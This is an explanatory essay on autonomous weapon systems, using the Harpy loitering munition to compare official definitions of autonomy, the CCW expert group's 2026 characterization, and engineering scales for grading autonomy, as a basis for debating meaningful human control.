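# Measuring autonomy in weapon systems, and whether limits set in advance amount to meaningful human control

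## What autonomous weapons are and who sets their limits

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have not agreed on an official definition, but most proposals are close to this one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the attack. The user therefore commits to force earlier than with other weapons, based on assumptions about later conditions, and may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where, or when.

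Many modern weapons steer themselves without meeting this description. A remotely piloted drone may hold its own course, but its crew picks each target and releases each missile. A guided missile may home in over many kilometres on a ship that somebody chose before firing. Weapons that pick their own targets are less common, though armed forces have had some for decades. An earlier SIPRI survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), found that most of these were defensive systems that people supervise and that fire by themselves only when an incoming threat leaves too little time for a human response. The only offensive type it found was the loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target. Most loitering weapons are remotely controlled, but four models then in service, all Israeli,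 could find, track and attack a target entirely on their own after launch.

### Harpy, from launch to impact

The oldest of the four is Harpy. Israel had destroyed air defences very effectively in its 1982 war in Lebanon with a mix of radar-homing missiles and decoy drones, and it developed Harpy out of that experience, to find and attack radar installations. Israel has since exported it widely. The manufacturer's current brochure, from IAI (2025), describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and uses the old slogan "fire and forget". Sales brochures exaggerate, but on this point independent accounts agree with it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari sets out the sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), and the SIPRI survey adds some of the mechanics:

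1. A crew launches Harpy towards a designated area. Nobody needs to know where the radars in that area are. The weapon gets there by satellite navigation or along a pre-programmed route.
2. Over the area it circles, and its seeker searches for radar emissions.
3. Its software compares each signal with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defence systems. Pre-programmed rules may rank the possible targets, so that the weapon moves on to a secondary one if it cannot find the kind at the top of the list.
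4. When a signal matches, Harpy dives on the radar that is sending it, and destroys itself in the attack.
5. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy aborts.

The library is an example of a target profile, the stored description that a weapon compares with what its sensors detect. The confidence threshold is how closely the two must match before the weapon may attack. Both are set before launch. The newer Harpy NG can then loiter for nine hours, long enough for one radar crew to leave and another to arrive elsewhere.

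The steps in this sequence that worry diplomats and lawyers are identifying, selecting and engaging a target, which they call critical functions. Some lists add acquiring and tracking. Harpy identifies a target when a signal matches the library, selects it when it settles on that one emitter, and engages it when it dives. Navigation and engine control are not critical functions, so a weapon could fly itself and still leave every critical function to a person.

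Activation is the moment when a person launches the weapon or switches it on, after which it can attack by itself. For Harpy that means launch, and for a gun that guards a ship it would mean switching it to automatic mode. In Sari's account, people do some of the identifying before launch, so activation doesn't cleanly separate their work from the machine's. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are a lawful category of target, build the profile and set the threshold. Harpy then determines whether a particular signal from a particular place belongs to that category. So Harpy picks its own targets, but people decided what sort of thing it would attack. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons comes from stressing one of these facts and forgetting the other.

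Some weapons can also operate at more than one level of autonomy. Harpy NG and a sister weapon, Harop, have a fully autonomous mode and a supervised mode, in which an operator watches through the weapon's sensors and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan fired Harops at Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, reportedly used the supervised mode. The fully autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences. The original Harpy has a single mode, in which it operates without human supervision after launch.

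### The people whose decisions shape an attack

No single person decides what Harpy hits. At least four roles matter, and they come into play at very different times.

| Role | When this person acts | What this person decides, in Harpy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development, often years before any attack | What the seeker can detect, how the software compares signals, when the weapon breaks off |
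| Legal reviewer | Before the armed forces adopt the weapon, and again if they modify it | Whether its expected use would be lawful, and under what conditions |
| Commander | While planning a particular attack | Whether to use Harpy at all, over which area, for how long, against which kinds of radar |
| Operator | At launch and, where the weapon allows it, afterwards | Setting up and launching the weapon; with the original Harpy, nothing after that |

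In real armed forces, these roles are less clearly divided than in the table. Boulanin and colleagues use "user" to mean anyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack, because several people may share those tasks. The roles of designers and users can also overlap. Sari credits the signature library and the confidence threshold to "designers and operators" without saying who does what. That division could matter a lot. Suppose one air force loads its own signatures the night before a mission, using fresh intelligence, while another buys a library it cannot alter. The two weapons might fly the same route and dive on the same radar, but the first would use a list drawn up by people who knew the battlefield, and the second a list drawn up by engineers with no particular battlefield in mind.

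Designers know how an autonomous weapon works but can only guess where it will be used, while commanders know the place and time but may have only a vague idea of how the software handles an unusual signal. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned that a system can seem predictable to its programmer and still produce results in the field that a commander could not foresee.

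### The law they work under

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs how all these people may use a weapon. Its main rules on attacks appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers generally regard these rules as customary law that binds every party to a conflict.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

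Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker can expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

The rule on precautions applies to the people who plan an attack or decide to carry it out. They must take every feasible step to check that the target is lawful, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

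Harpy is a fairly easy case for distinction because an operating enemy air-defence radar is clearly a military objective. Proportionality is harder, because matching a signal to the library identifies the type of radar but not what is around it. If the enemy has parked the radar next to a hospital, someone must have taken that into account before launch, because in the fully autonomous mode no person looks at the site before the weapon dives.

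Article 36 of the same Protocol applies much earlier, when a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has written a guide to these reviews, and its *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* reproduces part of the guide. Under the guide, reviewers should examine how the weapon is built and how the armed forces expect to use it, but they need not imagine every possible misuse. The ICRC also argues in the guide that states outside the Protocol have the same duty, since no state may use illegal weapons. When the guide appeared in 2006, only a limited number of states were known to have procedures for such reviews.

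A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. For example, a reviewer might clear Harpy only for use away from towns. The commander would receive this condition as an instruction and would have to draw a search area that stays away from towns. The weapon itself would not enforce the condition unless a designer had also built it in.

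### Where "meaningful human control" came from

None of these rules mentions human control or specifies how much a weapon needs. In April 2013 the British campaign organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision, introduced the phrase that came to stand for this missing requirement, "meaningful human control".

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) asked the British government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved. A minister had just told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The note said this would be entirely legal as long as the system properly assessed the legal principles and followed the rules of engagement.

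The paper already contained the continuing dispute over whether limits set in advance are enough. Article 36 accepted that some existing weapons, such as ship-mounted anti-missile systems, attack automatically, and that people defend their use on the ground that the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the systems run. Such limits plainly contributed to human control. But Article 36 added that no one expected a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It left fairly open how much more was needed.

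In November 2013, Article 36 presented the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its memorandum for the delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), asked, among other things, how far computer programming can operate as a form of human control. To show that the question already applied to existing weapons, it described artillery rounds then on sale. A commander chooses where the round will search, and the round strikes the first object in that area that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, though a school bus might match it too.

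The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. At a CCW meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it first. UNIDIR attributed its appeal to intuitive, plain language that governments and publics could discuss whatever their technical knowledge, and to the fact that nearly everyone wanted to keep some form of control over weapons. The phrase was also loose enough to be interpreted in different ways. Many speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether a person had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Some took control to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others thought that careful design and reliable behaviour could be enough, even if nobody decided on each attack. Harpy might meet the second standard but certainly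 fails the first.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was partly deliberate. In a background paper for diplomats, Article 36 (2016), Richard Moyes, who runs the organisation, explained that the phrase rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a fire button when a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. Moyes saw "a space for discussion and negotiation" between those two points. The word "meaningful" was intended to make states say what kind of control they required, a purpose missed by critics who complained that it was vague. "Appropriate" or "sufficient" would have raised the same question.

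Heather Roff, who worked with Moyes on the concept from 2014, has given a blunter account. In *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law after a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff recalled that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a ban. This is one participant's memory of private conversations, though it fits well enough with what Moyes published. Roff also argued that the control in question had always meant processes and rules that people create, and never physical control over the weapon, which nobody has over an arrow or a shell in flight either. That seems a correct but incomplete account of the early papers. The 2016 paper also said that a weapon operating for a longer time may need some means for people to step in and stop it, which is an important addition for a weapon that can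 circle for hours.

The wording states use is still ambiguous. The CCW's expert group has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons, and its text for the summer of 2026 called for human judgement and control suited to the context. According to Sari, delegations repeatedly objected that this was also vague and meant different things to different people.

The competing phrases reflect two questions, and both apply to Harpy. The first is how much independence a weapon has when people write the library and the machine picks the radar to attack. The second is whether the limits people set beforehand, such as the library, the search area and the hours of flight, keep them in control of an attack that none of them will see or approve.

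## How official definitions decide which weapons are autonomous

Official definitions of autonomous weapons set a threshold. Governments can attach rules to every weapon that meets it, such as an extra round of approval or a treaty limit, so a small change in wording can bring a whole class of weapons under the rules or exempt it. Engineers also grade autonomy on scales, but a rule needs a cutoff to determine which weapons it covers.

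The usual test is whether a weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention, but "select" and "intervention" are both ambiguous. Harpy picks one radar among several, but people wrote the list of radar types, so either the weapon or those people could be said to have selected the target. Similarly, an operator who watches the whole flight, ready to abort it, but never does so may or may not count as having intervened.

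### The American definition

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition to a 2012 Pentagon directive. The Pentagon reissued the directive, usually known by its number, 3000.09, as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2023. Its glossary counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, so the definition does not list identification separately.

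The directive has a subcategory, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, for weapons that let an operator step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. These weapons count as autonomous even with a supervisor because they can attack if the operator does nothing.

Semi-autonomous weapons fall below the threshold. The Pentagon intends them to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator decides what to attack, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach.

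A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. A class or type of target, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify. Harpy is autonomous under the directive because its library lists types of radar and nobody selects a particular group of radars.

Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch are hard to classify. Such a missile turns on its seeker in flight and homes in on something it finds, so in a mechanical sense the missile selects the target. The directive still treats it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. A crew that fired one at three warships it had tracked for an hour on an empty sea would be using a semi-autonomous weapon, but if it fired the same missile into a busy strait to look for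 any ship of the right type, the weapon would be autonomous. The same missile can fit both definitions because a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets and semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only the targets they selected.

Under the directive, most weapons classified as autonomous need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous weapons do not. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, mainly operator-supervised ones that defend crewed ships or bases and fire only at materiel. The directive does not apply to mines.

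Tan (July 2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating these definitions without replacing them. The Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had by then exposed how little agreement there was on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's phrase about targets an operator has selected is probably the hardest part to apply to AI. Suppose software analyzes the sensor feeds and proposes forty targets, and an officer clicks through them in a few minutes. The weapons that follow are semi-autonomous because an operator selected every target, yet the officer may be no better informed than the button-presser whom Moyes described in 2016. Redrawing the threshold would not help much, because the problem is how well the officer selects targets. The Pentagon handles that through a separate rule that designs must allow "appropriate levels of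 human judgment over the use of force".

### The Red Cross and British definitions

In its 2021 position on these weapons, the Red Cross defines them with more emphasis on what the user does not choose. After a person activates the weapon, it starts a strike by itself, based on information from its sensors and a "generalized target profile". The user therefore chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the strike. The Red Cross wants a treaty to regulate these weapons, and three days before the expert group's final session in 2026, it published a working paper on what a legally binding instrument should contain (ICRC, 2026).

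Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) explains that the target profile is a good basis for a definition because any system that independently finds and strikes targets must have one. Requiring the profile to be "generalized" excludes a missile that an operator has locked on to a tank, since any image it stores is of that particular tank. Harpy's library, by contrast, describes every radar of a given type, wherever it is. A landmine also meets the Red Cross definition, since enough weight on its plate is a generalized profile, though a very crude one.

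The British Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition in its 2011 doctrine note, reserving "autonomous" for a machine that understands a commander's higher-level intent and works out for itself how to bring about the result. A machine that followed fixed rules in response to its sensors was automated, however many targets it picked. That would include Harpy, which compares signals with a list.

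The British definition was so demanding that no weapon then in service anywhere met it, so a minister could promise never to field autonomous weapons without giving up any existing ones. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments. By August 2026 British diplomats were helping to refine the expert group's definition, which does not require the machine to understand anything.

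### How the expert group reached paragraph 25

The CCW's expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system, and the group calls this a working characterization to avoid the firmer word "definition". Sari quotes the adopted sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It has these elements:

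- one or more weapons and technological components "operating together";
- a capability to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life";
- no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

Nearly every one of these words has a history. In the draft of November 2024 the weapon was an "integrated combination" of parts. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dropped "identify" from the draft of May 2025, which left selecting and engaging. Two more versions of this section followed within days of each other that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by a disarmament programme that follows the talks. In December "identify" came back. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also described the combination as "functionally integrated".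 (GGE stands for the expert group, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

The phrase "functionally integrated" remained until the final week, when in den Bosch replaced it with "operate together", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on the afternoon of 31 August. Britain welcomed the change because the old phrase had no settled meaning. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was more precise and the new one might be broader.

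The revised text had also dropped the word "can". Russia, Britain, Pakistan and the United States, which agreed on little else, all wanted it back. Ireland pointed out that without it, the phrase "operate together to" identify and engage a target might seem to describe the designers' intent. China instead wanted to limit the text to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", and gave the example of a device for lighting up or marking a battlefield that might kill somebody in extreme circumstances. In den Bosch refused, arguing that a weapon's original purpose is a poor guide to its use. His example was the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot at aircraft but turned out to be a superb anti-tank weapon.

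Just before the report's adoption, in den Bosch read out the understandings the group had worked from. According to a United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant.

States also disagreed about the word "lethal". A September 2025 draft explained it as a capacity to cause death, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, but that explanation was later dropped. Korea, the United States and others later asked for "lethal force" in the main sentence. Panama objected that a civilian might lose a limb and live, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the text. The final wording helped address the dispute by referring to loss of life only as something the system is capable of causing. A separate subparagraph keeps a system in the category even when a particular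 use kills nobody.

### When people set the target categories

The return of "identify" created a problem because a weapon has to perform all the listed tasks to meet the definition. If the people who write a signature library do part of the identifying, a government could argue that its weapon only selects and engages targets, and therefore isn't autonomous. That argument could exclude Harpy and almost any other weapon with a target profile.

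A clause in the December 2025 draft provided that a system stays within the characterization even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In den Bosch presented the clause to observers in January 2026 as an answer to worries that "identify" would narrow the text, according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. A few of those present doubted it was enough.

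By the end of August the clause, which had earlier mentioned only operators, covered any human being who "designs, programs, or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Under a new exception, a system falls outside the characterization when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or targets themselves.

The final report keeps both parts. In den Bosch explained in the understandings he recorded on 4 September that a human's choice of a category or class does not exclude a system from the definition if the system itself determines which objects within that category to attack. The exception covers a "specific group of targets", by which he meant a group the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. This is almost exactly the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.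 Lawyers have a similar dispute about indiscriminate attacks, which IHL defines partly by whether a weapon can be directed at a "specific military objective". Some argue that a class of targets is specific enough (SIPRI 2023), but others disagree.

A weapon is still autonomous under paragraph 25 even if an engineer gives it a very narrow library and a very demanding confidence threshold. The exception does not cover the engineer, because it applies only to people involved in the attack, and the engineer may have finished work years earlier. A commander who restricts Harpy to one type of radar has also chosen only a category, so the weapon is still autonomous. Only a commander who picks out particular radars can take the attack outside the definition.

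Such limits may still have value. In den Bosch told delegates that "this characterization is not about human control", which the group dealt with in later paragraphs. France pointed out that a weapon outside the characterization must still comply with IHL. Under paragraph 25, a government cannot use the limits to avoid the discussion. Cameroon argued that human design and programming cannot by themselves establish meaningful control at the moment of force, but this is not part of the definition.

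The exception was the most contested part of the paragraph. Several delegations, along with the ICRC, wanted "group of specific targets", which Bangladesh thought would make it clear that a person had determined each target. In den Bosch replied that the word "group" would then add nothing. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer a weapon is deployed, and Brazil had proposed wording to deal with this. When in den Bosch proposed requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target, Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text. Turkey objected that it would cover loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles whose targets a person had chosen, and Singapore observed that nobody can specify the exact second at which a torpedo will hit. The meeting ended with two proposed replacements, "circumstances of engagement"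 from Britain and "timing of the attack" from the United States. The understandings read out on 4 September do not mention timing.

Paragraph 25 has another problem, which the debate mostly did not address. Its main sentence depends on what a system can do, which stays the same from one mission to the next, while the exception depends on what people do in a particular attack. A missile that can search for any ship of a certain type could therefore fall outside the definition in one attack, when its crew has picked out a flotilla, and inside it in another, when the crew has not. A lawyer reviewing the missile before its first use would have to treat it as both inside and outside the definition.

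### Sari's objections

Sari thinks paragraph 25 is a mixed success, partly because its wording changed from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". "Functionally integrated" suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for instance, would not have counted as part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. Components can operate together without the weapon needing each of them. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a possible target, a second may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The next engagement may use different equipment, so it may be impossible to list in advance what the autonomous weapon system consists of.

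In den Bosch answered that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids a term that delegations understood in different ways. The debate gives some reason to doubt this. Pakistan accepted the new phrase on condition that it covered components spread across separate units, while Bangladesh feared that it would make networks harder to classify. Australia understood the text to exclude software that only supplies information to an autonomous weapon. These positions may be compatible, but no one in the room established that they were.

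Sari also objects that, read literally, the paragraph could cover a radar or a piece of analytical software simply because it is capable of contributing to an autonomous attack. States might then have to put such equipment through a weapons review even though it is not a weapon. This reading seems to stretch the sentence a little, because it is the combination that must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and a radar alone cannot engage anything. But Sari is right that the paragraph gives no way of deciding where a combination ends, so it would not help a cautious reviewer facing a network of two hundred sensors.

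In a working paper, Sari (2026) also argues that negotiators have put too much weight on the conjunctions joining "identifying", "selecting" and "engaging", and should instead look at how the operator and the system divide the work. This approach fits Harpy better than any argument about the word "and", because people and the machine both take part in identifying its target. However, it would probably not give the simple yes or no that a treaty needs on whether a weapon is autonomous.

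### Four weapons compared

The table applies the definitions to four weapons. The missile's operator locks it on to a vehicle before firing. The gun, which many warships carry as a last defence, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles when the crew switches it to automatic. The drone's pilot picks a target on a screen, and software then follows that target for the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link.

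| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | Older British | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated | Autonomous |
| Missile locked on by its operator | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Automated | Autonomous, if it is capable of killing |
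| Drone that homes by itself at the end | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

Harpy counts as autonomous under the other three definitions but not under the British one, which requires a weapon to have "understanding". The other three are based on what a weapon does to its targets, whether or not it understands why.

Weapons like the gun are common. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision. These systems worry people less than most autonomous weapons do. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that they stay close to their users and have simple, fixed target profiles, namely projectiles in the sky, so an operator can understand what might set them off. They are still autonomous under the American and Red Cross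 definitions, because neither has an exception for weapons that are easy to understand.

Under paragraph 25, the gun's classification depends on the word "capable". The gun is meant to destroy missiles, which normally kills nobody, but if it could also fire on a helicopter that approached too fast, it is capable of causing loss of life. Its defensive purpose makes no difference. Czechia asked the group not to include air defences and similar systems automatically, but the understandings of 4 September do little to meet that request. Czechia's best chance is subparagraph (c), which leaves the characterization open to later changes. The December draft of that subparagraph expressly mentioned excluding certain types of systems.

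All four definitions exclude the drone as long as its software follows the one vehicle that the pilot marked. If that vehicle disappears behind a barn and the software, by design, pursues another truck of the same type, the drone becomes autonomous under every definition but the British one, because it is now using a generalized profile and nobody has selected the second truck. If the tracker switches to the wrong truck by mistake, the American and expert-group wordings may lead to different results. Under the American wording, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon with a fault, because nobody intended it to select a target. Under the expert group's wording, which tests what the drone is capable of, a critic could argue that it had selected one.

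## Scales for grading how autonomous a weapon is

Engineers were grading the autonomy of machines decades before diplomats tried to define autonomous weapons. Some of their scales measure only how little a machine depends on people, while others also measure how hard its task is. Researchers have applied both kinds to weapons, so two reasonable scales can give different results for which of two weapons is more autonomous.

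### Ten levels of automation

The most widely copied scale began underwater. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects, and proposed ten ways of dividing the work between an operator and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated them in roughly these terms:

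1. The computer gives no help, and a person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
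10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

For a weapon, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the operator is distracted or jamming has cut the radio link, the attack goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards, which matters a good deal when searching a seabed but makes no difference to the people a weapon hits.

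The original Harpy is at level 10 after launch. Harpy NG is at about level 6 in its supervised mode, because the operator can still abort the attack. It is at about level 10 when its crew selects the other mode.

A single level also lumps together different kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and graded each one separately from manual to fully automatic. In the earlier example, an officer clicks through forty targets that software has proposed. The older scale puts this system at level 5, since nothing happens without approval. On the four-part scheme, the choice of action is still at level 5, but the analysis is close to 10, because the software has turned raw sensor feeds into a list of targets before the officer sees anything. The grade for analysis is therefore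 the more relevant one to the worry that officers merely press buttons.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. Their main criteria were the effects on the people using the system: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary, though for a weapon most people would probably put those consequences first.

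### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually speak of a person being in, on or out of the loop, rather than of ten levels. Boulanin and Verbruggen take their version of these terms from Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 sorted armed robots into three groups. With a human in the loop, the robot uses force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without any human input. These groups correspond fairly well to levels 1 to 5, level 6 and levels 7 to 10, respectively. Engineers call it "sliding autonomy" when a system moves between groups during a mission.

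The phrase "in the loop" is memorable but easily misused. Heather Roff told Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, that it may hinder thinking about what is wrong with these weapons. Roff referred to what the British Ministry of Defence calls the Empty Hangar Problem, which is that nobody expects to find a hangar empty because the aircraft has gone to war on its own initiative. Because people will always decide to send the weapon, a person is, in a loose enough sense, in the loop of every weapon ever made, including Harpy.

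### Adding the difficulty of the job

A washing machine completes its cycle without help, but hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, used this example to argue that independence from people is only part of autonomy. ALFUS came out of a working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had sponsored since 2003. It has three axes:

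- Human independence is how much of the sensing, planning, deciding and acting the system does for itself.
- Mission complexity covers such things as time limits, precision, coordination with others, adversaries and rules of engagement.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, visibility, moving objects, radio interference and other features of the surroundings.

Evaluators score a system on detailed metrics under each axis, such as the percentage of the mission that the system's onboard processors plan and carry out. The weighted average of these metrics is the axis's score. Evaluators could then average the three scores into a single number, but Huang and colleagues thought this would be "probably an over-simplified index".

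They were right to be wary, and they also acknowledged that the steps between consecutive levels of autonomy may not be equal. If going from 3 to 4 requires a small software update and going from 8 to 9 requires a scientific breakthrough, an average of the levels is hard to interpret. How to measure independence in humans was also still an open question in 2007.

ALFUS fits weapons poorly. Its definition of an unmanned system includes "unattended munitions" but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so it is unclear whether Harpy qualifies. ALFUS engineers and arms-control diplomats would also interpret a high score differently. Huang and colleagues suggested that risk increases with the gap between what a mission demands and what the system can do, which would make a more capable system safer for a given job. Diplomats worry that a weapon capable of attacking by itself will do so in the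 wrong place.

### Counting autonomy in existing weapons

Boulanin and Verbruggen, drawing on the analyst Paul Scharre, distinguish three dimensions of autonomy:

- the relationship between person and machine, which is what the loop describes;
- the sophistication of the machine's decisions, from automatic through automated to autonomous;
- the functions that the machine performs by itself.

How autonomous Harpy is depends on what the scale measures. In its fully autonomous mode, people are out of the loop. In terms of sophistication, many engineers would call it merely automated, because it only decides whether a signal matches its library. By function, it is autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen found sophistication hard to measure in practice, and experts disagreed about where its categories began and ended. They organised their 2017 survey by function.

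The survey covered 381 military systems that were in service or under development in 12 countries, mostly large arms producers. It found that 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed; for the other 11, this was unclear. The researchers tried to find at least three independent sources for each system and colour-coded the information by reliability, since much of it came from company websites, press reports and YouTube videos. They left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, which would have needed a separate study.

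Movement was the most common autonomous function. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct their own motion in some way. However, most of the systems described as navigating autonomously only followed a series of coordinates that a person had entered.

At least 154 systems used autonomy for some part of targeting, and they divided as follows:

| What the targeting software did | Number of systems |
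|---|---|
| Advised an operator, who decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helped with targeting, but public sources left it unclear whether the system could attack by itself | 31 |
| Found or classified targets for others, almost always from an unarmed system | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems were defensive. That is the number of weapon types in an incomplete sample that excluded missiles, so it does not show how many such weapons exist or how often armed forces let them fire by themselves. It also dates from April 2017, when, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, machine learning in weapons was still experimental.

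Roff's dataset included missiles and bombs. It covered weapons in service with five leading arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France) and grew from just over 230 systems in March 2016 to 284 that November. It was limited to weapons from those countries' own large manufacturers, so it left out Harpy and Israel's other loitering weapons.

Roff coded nearly every ability as one if a weapon had it and zero if it did not. In *Expert Meeting* (2016), a Red Cross report on a conference in Switzerland, she explained that this avoided having to decide whether a weapon was "autonomous" or merely "automatic". A missile that matches targets to a library gets a one, and so does a ship's gun that ranks incoming missiles and fires at them. Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, list 15 key variables, most of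 which go into three indices:

| Index | Main abilities it combines |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, navigating, homing, staying in an area for a long time |
| Self-direction | Identifying targets, telling target images apart, ranking targets, acquiring them |
| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals and planning, changing its own goals, learning |

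Each index is a weighted sum of a weapon's abilities, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1.0. A weapon's score is (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …), where each x is 1 if the weapon has a given ability and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that ability's weight.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, while few if any had the abilities that make up self-determination. Some could change their plans after launch, but this usually meant changing course rather than changing the attack. Roff also found that homing and navigation developed from the 1960s, followed by identifying and ranking targets in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2016 the trend was towards better target identification and communication between weapons.

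These indices are good for tracking trends, as Roff and Moyes intended, but less useful for deciding which weapons need controls. If the five abilities under self-determination had equal weights, Harpy would score 0.2, because it decides to engage without human approval but does not set goals, change them, learn or share information with other weapons. The decision to engage matters most to lawyers, but it would count for only a fifth of one index, so a weapon that attacks entirely by itself would be rated very low on self-determination.

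### The argument over levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, called levels of autonomy counter-productive in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, and a briefing by the board recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

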